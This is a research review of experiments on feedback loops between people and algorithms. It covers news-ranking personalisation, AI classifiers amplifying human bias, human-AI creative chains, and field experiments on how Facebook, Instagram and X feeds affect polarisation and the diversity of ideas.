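In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a simple news site and recruited US residents to use it. Each participant saw ten headlines about the same event, two from each of five political positions between extreme left and extreme right. The positions were those of the news outlets, and each headline carried a left, centre or right label. Participants clicked one headline, read the article and said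 whether they would like or share it on social media. They did this once for each of four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

In the researchers' model, the chance that someone clicks on the article at rank r is proportional to

β¹⁰⁻ʳ × C

Here β is the factor by which an article's chance grows when it moves up one place, and C is how often people with this reader's views choose articles of that slant. A click adds 1 point to the article's popularity, and a like or share adds η more. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers form three groups, each with its own ranking. A reader's points count in full in their own group's ranking and are multiplied by 1 − λ in the other two. A higher λ therefore means more personalisation, and a higher η rewards engagement more.

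Suppose a right-leaning reader clicks on an article and shares it. If λ and η are both 0, the article gains 1 point in all three rankings, which are then identical. If λ is 1 and η is 100, it gains 101 points in the right-leaning readers' ranking and none in the others. The next reader sees a list reordered by these points.

D'Ignazi and colleagues first measured how people behave without feedback by showing 432 participants lists of articles in a random order that never changed. β was 1.09, so participants were about 2.2 times (1.09⁹) as likely to click on an article in first place as on the same article in tenth place. Centrists chose articles of their own slant about twice as often as chance would predict, and people with extreme views about 1.5 times as often. Participants on the extreme left liked or shared about 50 per cent of the articles they clicked on, compared with about 47 per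 cent for those on the extreme right and between 30 and 40 per cent for everyone else.

Together, these habits can push extreme articles up the list. Readers with extreme views tend to click on extreme articles from their own side, and they like or share more of what they read. If likes and shares earn many points, these articles climb. More moderate readers on the same side then see them near the top and click on them more often, which adds further points. Personalisation strengthens the effect because it removes the clicks of people with other views, which would otherwise limit the articles' rise.

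The researchers put the measured habits into their model and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. More personalisation and a higher reward for engagement both made clicks more extreme and more polarised, and personalisation had the stronger effect on polarisation. The effect levelled off after 200 to 300 readers. One likely reason is that position matters only mildly, since even permanent first place can at most slightly more than double an article's chance of a click.

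### What happened with live rankings

D'Ignazi and colleagues then ran the loop with 1,534 new participants. They compared a neutral ranking (λ = 0, η = 0) with one that combined full personalisation and a strong reward for engagement (λ = 1, η = 100). Each version ran three times for each of the four topics, which makes 24 separate runs with about 253 readers each. The average positions of the articles show how far the rankings moved apart (1 is the top of the list):

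| Slant of article | Neutral ranking | Personalised, left-leaning readers | Personalised, right-leaning readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

Under the personalised ranking, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20 per cent more on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 per cent less on centrist ones. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly.

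Clicks moved further from the centre on all four topics, but the change was not statistically significant for climate change. The gap between what left- and right-leaning readers clicked on grew for every topic except gender policies. This exception fits the proposed mechanism, because in the first experiment people with extreme views were less drawn to extreme articles on gender policies than on other topics, and right-leaning participants liked and shared less. Across topics and settings, the simulated and observed levels of polarisation had a correlation of 0.88.

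Each condition had only three runs. The researchers' main tests treat every click as a separate observation, although each reader's list depends on what earlier readers clicked. Grouping the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 gave the same pattern of significant results. But if each run counts as one observation, no single topic can provide strong evidence, because all three personalised runs would come out above all three neutral ones by chance alone one time in 20.

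The experiment also changed two settings at once, so only the simulations separate the effect of personalisation from that of the engagement reward. Both versions contained feedback, since clicks reordered the neutral list too. The comparison therefore shows that one kind of loop polarises clicks more than another, but not how much either differs from a fixed list.

These results all concern audience polarisation. Each participant saw only one list per topic, so the loop ran through successive readers, not through changes in any one reader. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's beliefs shifted, a question field experiments on real platforms have addressed. Liking and sharing were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful or more combative when their friends can see what they share.

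### A small bias that grows inside the AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments, with 1,401 participants in total, on a loop in which an AI learns people's mistakes and other people then learn them from the AI. In the main experiment, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

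The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements and gave it 300 new sets. It classified 65 per cent of them as more sad. A new group of 50 people then did the task, first alone and later with the AI. In each trial with the AI, they answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers measured bias from the first answers, so it could not come from copying the AI's response to the same faces.

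For comparison, Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the AI. The table gives the percentage of sets judged more sad at each step:

| Step | Chain with AI | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| AI or second group, after learning from the first | 65.3 | 54.8 |
| New group, working alone | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| New group, with the AI or a human partner | 56.3 | 51.5 |

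The new group's bias grew from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials with the AI to 61.4 per cent in the last. Bias did not change significantly with human partners.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the judgements it learned from were unreliable. If labels are completely random but 53 per cent of them are "sad", a program's best strategy is to answer "sad" every time. When the researchers trained the classifier on labels like these, it did that. When they used correct labels and switched enough of them to create the same 3-point bias, the classifier's bias was also 3 points. The participants' judgements were correct 63 per cent of the time, and the bias of the classifier trained on them fell between these two cases.

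The biased AI answered 66 per cent of questions correctly, slightly more than the people who had trained it, so following it was not obviously a mistake. Participants changed their answers 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11 per cent when a human partner disagreed.

This influence came partly from the stronger bias in the AI's answers and partly from people's readiness to trust an AI. Glickman and Sharot told another group that the AI's answers came from a person, and the share of "sad" judgements rose only to 55.3 per cent by the last block. They told a fourth group that human answers came from an AI, and the share rose to 54.6 per cent, although correctly labelled human answers had produced no significant bias.

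In another experiment, accurate AI made people's estimates more accurate. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and worked with three simple programs in turn. After they worked with a program that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A program that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Relative to the usual variation, the two programs influenced people equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

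People can also pass on what they learn from machines. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) followed successive generations of people who learned a task from their predecessors. It reports that populations with machine players earned more than all-human ones in the first through fourth generations after the start.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. They asked it for photos of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the images showed white men. Participants were asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces. Those who saw some of the generated images picked a white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing them and 38 per cent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28 to 27 per cent. This experiment and the one with the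 dots tested only the system's effect on people, because nothing the participants did changed the images or the programs.

Even the experiment with faces ran the loop only once, from people to an AI to new people. The researchers did not retrain the AI on the last group's answers, so the "snowball effect" they describe is an extrapolation. A second AI would have been trained on more biased judgements, and the bias might have grown again. But practice reduced the bias. The first group's share of "sad" judgements fell from 57 per cent in the first block to 52 per cent in the rest, and the later groups also lost their initial bias while they worked alone. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasts after people stop working with the AI.

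A shared bias also differs from conformity. If everyone's judgement shifts by the same amount, the average changes but people still differ from one another as much as before. Glickman and Sharot replicated several of their results in follow-up experiments, but no outside team appears to have published a replication.

### Ideas passed from one person to the next

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI makes people's ideas more alike. They asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, each person saw and ranked several example ideas. In the control condition, these were the six latest ideas from earlier participants in the same condition. In the other conditions, ChatGPT had written a few or many of the examples, and the researchers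 labelled these as AI ideas in some conditions but not in others.

Each new human idea became an example for the next participants, and every chain restarted after 20 ideas. The researchers planned seven chains for each combination of object and condition, 175 in all. They measured collective diversity as the typical distance between ideas, using a language model that places ideas with similar meanings close together.

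In the chains without AI, ideas became more alike over time. With many AI examples they did not, and the whole collection of ideas was more diverse than in the control condition, contrary to the usual fear of conformity. With only a few AI examples, diversity changed at about the same rate as without AI, and its overall level was slightly higher only when the AI ideas were unlabelled. AI examples did not make the ideas more creative in any condition, according to a program trained to imitate human ratings of originality.

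Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people in a chain settle on similar ideas because they keep seeing each other's, and that AI examples interrupt this. ChatGPT wrote its ideas without seeing any of the chains, so they worked much like the fresh real data that limit model collapse. The experiment therefore had a feedback loop between people, but the AI was not part of it. A chatbot that read the chain and built on it might have reinforced the convergence. Ashkinaze and colleagues also distinguish seeing AI ideas among human ones from working directly with a chatbot. Several other experiments have found that working directly with a chatbot makes people's output more alike.

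### Groups of people and AI agents

Other experiments let an AI respond to what people have just written. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) placed people, copies of GPT-4o or a mixture of both on a grid of 25 positions. All the grids began with the same story, about a man who cannot find his key because his cat has been playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at each position chose a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it.

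The researchers measured diversity by how little the stories' words overlapped. In the AI-only network, diversity started high but fell as the stories drifted towards themes such as dreams and the cosmos. In the mixed network, it started low, rose more than in the other two networks and ended highest. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while GPT-4o brought in new material. Despite this variety, raters gave the mixed network's stories an average of 2.3 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 3.6 for the AI-only network. The reported totals imply that only about 41 per cent of the mixed network's contributors were people, fewer than intended.

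A larger follow-up from the same group, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, had 1,363 human participants and 7,865 AI agents. The mixed networks were again the most diverse, and this time their stories were also highly creative. People in the mixed networks wrote more varied stories than people who saw only other people's work. Combining different AI models, such as GPT and Claude, gave part of the same benefit.

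In the 2025 experiment, AI supplied novelty while people preserved continuity. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, cites the experiment as evidence of the reverse.

Whether people or AI contribute more variety seems to depend on the task. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 333 people and a number of AI agents wrote stories in chains, with stages for a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. The all-AI chains produced less diverse stories than the all-human ones, though raters found them more creative. The chains began with a writing prompt rather than an existing story, so people had no original details to preserve. When one person wrote the plan and AI did the rest, the stories became more diverse and remained as creative as those from the all-AI chains. The added diversity lasted through all the later AI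 stages. Having a person make the final revisions also increased diversity, but made the stories less creative.

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) showed that more varied guesses do not always lead to better scores. Players tried to guess a hidden word from scores that showed how close in meaning each guess was, and each player passed the best guess from their round to the next player. Over ten rounds, 58 per cent of the guesses in groups of people and AI players were different words, compared with 37 per cent in AI-only groups and 86 per cent when one person played all the rounds alone, but the mixed groups scored best. The AI-only groups kept trying words close to the previous best guess, even when its score was poor. In the mixed groups, the AI players guessed more varied words and scored higher than they did among themselves.

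None of these experiments with AI agents retrained the underlying model. People's latest stories or guesses reached it only through its prompt, so the experiments cannot show whether the variety that people add would survive in the next version of a model.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these multi-round experiments that concerns opinions. It ran for eight rounds on a similar grid, using the question of whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Roughly half of the starting statements were "yes" answers and the rest were "no" answers. The researchers scored each statement as 1, 0 or −1 and measured polarisation as the variance of these scores. The variance fell from nearly 1 at the start to 0.45 in the all-human network, an average of 0.36 in networks of Grok agents (Grok is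 the chatbot built into X), and 0.20 in the mixed network.

The low figure for the mixed network partly reflects conformity, because statements that answered "no" disappeared from it. The instructions also encouraged agreement by requiring participants to choose and rewrite the answer their group would most likely accept, rather than the one they believed. When Gaubert and colleagues asked Grok agents for their own opinions instead, the final variance averaged 0.57.

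The researchers ran the all-human and mixed networks only once each and call the results preliminary. For the 21 comparable runs with Grok agents alone, the reported margin of error implies that the final variance had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across runs. If networks with people vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

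## Field experiments on social media feeds and polarisation

D'Ignazi and colleagues' work on news rankings left open whether a different feed changes people's attitudes as well as their clicks. Field experiments can test this. Researchers recruit people who already use a platform, randomly give some of them a different feed, and later compare the groups' survey answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in every other way, so researchers can attribute a clear difference between them to the feed. Comparing heavy and light users would not show the feed's effect, because people with strong political views may spend more time on social media.

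Some researchers work with the social media company, which changes the ranking on its servers and can supply tens of thousands of participants. Others pay people to change a setting or to install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear on the screen. Extensions let independent researchers test rankings that no company offers, but usually only on desktop computers.

### Three experiments during the 2020 election

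Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for three months. Meta did not pay the academics and could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

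People with the chronological feed used the platforms less. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. The chronological group therefore spent 21 per cent less time there than the ranked group. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a post on a statistics blog, suggests that a feedback loop made the drop larger, because people who logged in less also posted less, received fewer likes and comments, and then logged in even less.

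Facebook's chronological feed contained 43 per cent less uncivil content than its algorithmic feed, but 15 per cent more political content and 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarisation or polarisation on issues on Facebook or Instagram.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber idea more directly, with 23,377 Facebook users. They used Facebook's estimates of political leaning to identify friends, groups and pages on each user's own side, and moved their content down the treatment group's feeds. Like-minded sources made up 36.2 per cent of the content the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for the control group. More than half of the replacement content came from politically neutral sources rather than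 from the other side.

Participants saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to comment on or share the ones they did see, which partly offset the change. The new feed altered the data they fed back to Facebook, but some of that data still indicated that they wanted like-minded posts. Their attitudes did not detectably change on any of eight measures, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

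In the third experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Meta advertised the study to 14.6 million users and 193,880 of them (1.3 per cent) agreed to take part. Without reshares, participants saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but were no less polarised. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and found that removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on polarisation either.

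Meta and the academics drew different conclusions. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarisation. The project's academic leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might be too short, that people had already used the platforms for years, and that people also get information elsewhere. Michael Wagner, who evaluated the collaboration from outside, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

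### Emergency measures during the experiment

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) criticised the comparison in the chronological-feed study, which used Meta's ranked feed as the control condition. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed, which were meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. The study did not report these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24 per cent lower during a period that began on 3 November and covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

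Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could account for between a fifth and a half of that difference. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was about 59. Assuming the measures did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed's share would normally have been about 78 (59/0.76) if they reduced it by 24 per cent throughout, or about 68 if they did so only on those 51 days.

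Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues consider this caveat insufficient, because the control condition changed partway through the experiment and the public still doesn't know when Meta made most of the changes or exactly what they were.

The criticism is mainly about misinformation, but it also limits what we can conclude from the result on polarisation. The chronological feed did no better than a ranked feed that, for more than half of the experiment, contained unusually little untrustworthy news. It might have done better against Facebook's normal ranking. The same problem affects the other two experiments, which ran during the same election against the same default feed.

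### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments changed the feeds of people who had already used the ranked version, often for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested switching people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. X lets users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow and an algorithmic feed that adds posts from other accounts. In summer 2023, the researchers paid active US users to stay on one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. X was not involved. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

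Among the 1,206 participants who started with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. People who switched also became less favourable towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime.

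Among the 3,759 who started with the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on political views. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.045. A full reversal of the 0.12 shift would lie far outside that range, so imprecise measurement alone probably doesn't explain the asymmetry.

Neither change significantly altered affective polarisation or party identification. The conservative shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. If so, the algorithm increased ideological polarisation, the distance between the parties' supporters on policy, without making them dislike each other more. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

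### How new follows make the effect last

Gauthier and colleagues had some participants install an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both versions of their feed, to see what the algorithm promoted. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3 per cent. Posts by political activists were 27 per cent more common, while posts by news organisations were 58 per cent less common.

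People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feed too. At the end of the experiment, the researchers looked at what each participant's chronological feed would show, whichever feed they had been using. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60 per cent, higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

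This is direct evidence for part of the feedback loop in a deployed system. The feed influenced which accounts people followed, and those accounts then shaped what the feed showed them. This loop could also explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. Participants who had used the algorithm before the experiment did not significantly change whom they followed when they left it, so they kept seeing accounts it may have introduced them to.

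The experiment does not show that the loop reinforces itself. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether the new follows led the algorithm to recommend more conservative accounts, or whether opinions continued to shift after seven weeks. They also did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Their account of persistence combines results from two groups, and people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest, for instance in how much they want to control what they see. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they cannot rule out differences in personality.

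The shift towards conservative positions may be specific to X in 2023, and the same kind of ranking might favour other views elsewhere. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever attracts engagement, which happened to be conservative content there at the time.

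### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of hostile political posts in participants' X feeds, rather than comparing feeds that the platform already offers. They used an LLM to check political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. Before the intervention, hostile posts made up about 11 per cent of what participants saw.

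The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, with three days of normal use followed by seven of altered feeds. It had two parts, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 participants, a browser extension moved hostile posts down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, with 529 participants, the extension added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics.

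Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, as each 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 degrees to somewhere between 4 and 5 degrees. But the two parts of the experiment support each other, because the effects are similar in size and opposite in direction.

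The extension also inserted short surveys into the feed. Participants reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw more of them. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended. Piccardi and colleagues did not test how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

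Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects would appear over a longer period and on several platforms. Their browser extension changed the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit together for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which they had chosen through a competition among researchers:

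- moving up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- doing the same while moving down insults, moral outrage and similar content
- replacing political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones that an LLM expects supporters of both parties to value
- adding news on topics that interest the user, from 95 credible outlets of varied political slant

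Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, as participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The index also includes questions about having friends in each party, so the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing.

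All five rankings reduced the index, but only two had individually significant effects. Adding news reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations, and moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced it by 0.042. Adding news did not increase people's knowledge of the news.

The evidence for an effect is moderate. The overall result is significant at the 5 per cent level, but it was one of ten main outcomes Stray and colleagues tested, which makes a chance finding somewhat more likely. Empathy between the groups and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 completed the last survey, in January 2025. The researchers found no sign that some rankings led more people to drop out than others, but those who stayed may still differ from ordinary users.

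Participants with the alternative feeds spent slightly less time per day on Facebook (about 22 seconds) and Reddit (about 12 seconds), but slightly more on X (about 19 seconds). They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. A platform that adopted such a ranking would therefore not necessarily lose engagement, although some users might enjoy it less.

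### How large the effects are

According to Stray and colleagues, affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of that increase. Piccardi and colleagues similarly equate their effects with 3 to 3.6 years. However, they measured only warmth towards the other party, while affective polarisation also depends on warmth towards one's own.

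Such comparisons give a sense of scale but can mislead. Neither team measured what happened after people returned to their normal feeds, so the results don't show that a different feed would permanently remove two and a half years of polarisation. Stray and colleagues also suspect that users had fully adjusted to the new rankings by the end of the experiment, in which case the effect would last while the new ranking stayed in place but would not grow from year to year.

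Other methods have produced larger immediate changes. A meta-analysis by Holliday and colleagues, cited by Stray and colleagues, found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees across attempts to reduce hostility between the parties. Most of these were single sessions, such as reading a text or having a conversation. It is unclear how long the effects last or how to deliver such sessions to a whole country, whereas a platform could apply a new ranking to all its users at once.

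### Why the results differ

The main results for affective polarisation are:

| Change to the feed | Platform | Participants | Length of the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Facebook, Instagram | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Fewer like-minded sources | Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Algorithm switched on | X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | None detected |
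| Algorithm switched off | X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Fewer hostile posts | X | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| More hostile posts | X | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Five alternative rankings | Facebook, X, Reddit | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The successful experiments probably worked partly because they selected posts by their content. Changing the source or order of posts alters many things at once, and these changes may cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed, for instance, had less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources, the uncivil share of the feed fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, removed nearly all the hostile posts, which had made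 up a tenth of the content in the feeds they studied.

Platforms also differ in how much politics they show. Political posts made up about 7 per cent of what the median US Facebook user saw in 2020. Among participants in the hostile-posts experiment on X, the figure was 32 per cent, partly because the researchers excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any politics. When a feed contains more political posts, reranking them can change more of what the user sees.

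The results also conflict less than they seem to, because an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is easy to miss. For most of their measures, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than about 0.1 for Facebook's users as a whole. Among the participants, however, their experiment could detect a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

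Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions about current events but not on feelings towards the parties, which they say change little over short periods. Lasting effects of earlier exposure may also explain some of the null results on Facebook, but not all of them. The experiment that reduced content from like-minded sources moved their posts down even when participants already followed those accounts, and participants' attitudes still did not change.

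Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that imitated YouTube and manipulated its recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* by Penn's Computational Social Science Lab. The result is evidence against people quickly adopting extreme views, but filter bubbles are supposed to work over months or years of viewing.

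### What the experiments leave unchanged

Field experiments allow part of the feedback loop to operate. The platform keeps using each participant's clicks and follows to choose which posts to offer next in the altered feed. But the participants are too few to influence the system as a whole. About 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month in late 2020, so the experiment with like-minded sources involved only one in every 10,000 of them, and Facebook continued to train its ranking on everyone else's behaviour.

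As Iyer notes, people with a chronological feed still saw posts from users whose own feeds were ranked. If the ranked feed makes people write angrier posts, some of those posts would have reached both groups and reduced the difference between them. People can also use algorithmic feeds on other platforms. Iyer reports that participants in the chronological-feed study spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube.

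Changing everyone's feed could therefore have a larger effect. If calmer feeds led people to share calmer posts, which made feeds calmer still, and each round added half the effect of the one before, the reduction of 0.027 standard deviations would eventually double. None of these experiments measured how much each round adds. Stray and colleagues expect the wider effects to be helpful, because earlier research suggests that less polarised users like and share less polarising content.

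The experiments also left creators' incentives unchanged. Politicians, journalists and influencers write for the feed ranking most of their audience gets, and an experiment on a few thousand people gives them no reason to change. If a platform rewarded constructive posts for all users, creators might write more of them, but they might also learn to write hostile posts that the classifier misses.

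Predictions about the effects of changing every user's feed are uncertain, even for outcomes simpler than polarisation. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated moving all users to a chronological feed. On average, each user retweeted 1.5 fewer posts in the simulation, but engagement increased in about a third of the months.

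The experiments also started after years of exposure to ranked feeds. If those feeds had already changed people's views, contacts and habits by 2020, three months without the ranking would not necessarily undo that. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference in effect between people who had joined Facebook earlier and later, but say that researchers need longer experiments and studies of new users. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that an increase might have a stronger effect.

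### Reducing polarisation and causing it

An intervention can reduce polarisation even if the normal feed did not cause it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one of the two most effective rankings added news from sources that participants might otherwise never have seen. Adding this news reduced polarisation slightly, but that does not show that the platforms' own ranking had made people more hostile.

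To find out whether ranking causes polarisation, researchers have to compare a platform's actual algorithm with a realistic alternative. In experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, they compared it with a chronological feed and found no effect on affective polarisation. These experiments only tested changes lasting weeks or months in existing users' feeds, so ranking could still have an effect that builds up over years. The experiment on X did show that an algorithm can shift policy views.

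Piccardi and colleagues found that adding hostile posts to people's feeds made them colder towards the other party. A normal feed would have this effect if its ranking showed people more such posts than they would otherwise see. They think engagement-based ranking probably does, because political posts received more engagement than other posts. But hostile political posts received no more engagement than moderate ones, so ranking might increase hostility mainly by showing more political posts of every kind. Its effect on the amount of politics people see varies by platform. X's algorithm increased the share of political posts from 46.5 to 50.2 per cent in 2023, while Facebook's ranked feed in 2020 contained less politics than the chronological one.

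## Experiments on whether AI assistants make people more alike

An AI assistant produces its own words and ideas and may give similar ones to millions of users, whereas a ranked feed mostly shows people what other people have written.

If two writers each choose one of 50 plots at random, they pick the same plot 2 per cent of the time. If both follow an assistant that suggests one of the same five plots at random, they match 20 per cent of the time. If each follows it only half the time, they match 6.5 per cent of the time. Every suggestion may be good, so neither writer has any reason to notice the overlap. Ten assistants, each suggesting a different set of five plots, would bring the figure back to 2 per cent if writers spread evenly across them. The risk of conformity therefore depends on how much different models' suggestions overlap and how readily people follow them.

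### Different models, similar answers

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 LLMs and 102 people three tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the first, respondents suggested creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers. In the second, they started from a word such as "candle" and wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the third, they listed ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible.

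To compare answers, the researchers used an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Wenger and Kenett's vectors had 384 numbers. They subtracted the similarity from 1 to get a distance, and averaged it over pairs of respondents:

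| Test | Average distance between LLMs | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The LLM figures come from seven models made by seven different developers, so similarity within a model family cannot explain the result. Belonging to the same family also made little difference. In a version of the first test with more objects, five versions of Meta's Llama had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the unrelated models. Individually, the models' answers were slightly more original than people's on two of the tests and less original on the third.

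Phrasing accounts for some of the similarity. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers in the first test, the gap between models (0.708) and people (0.850) was half as large.

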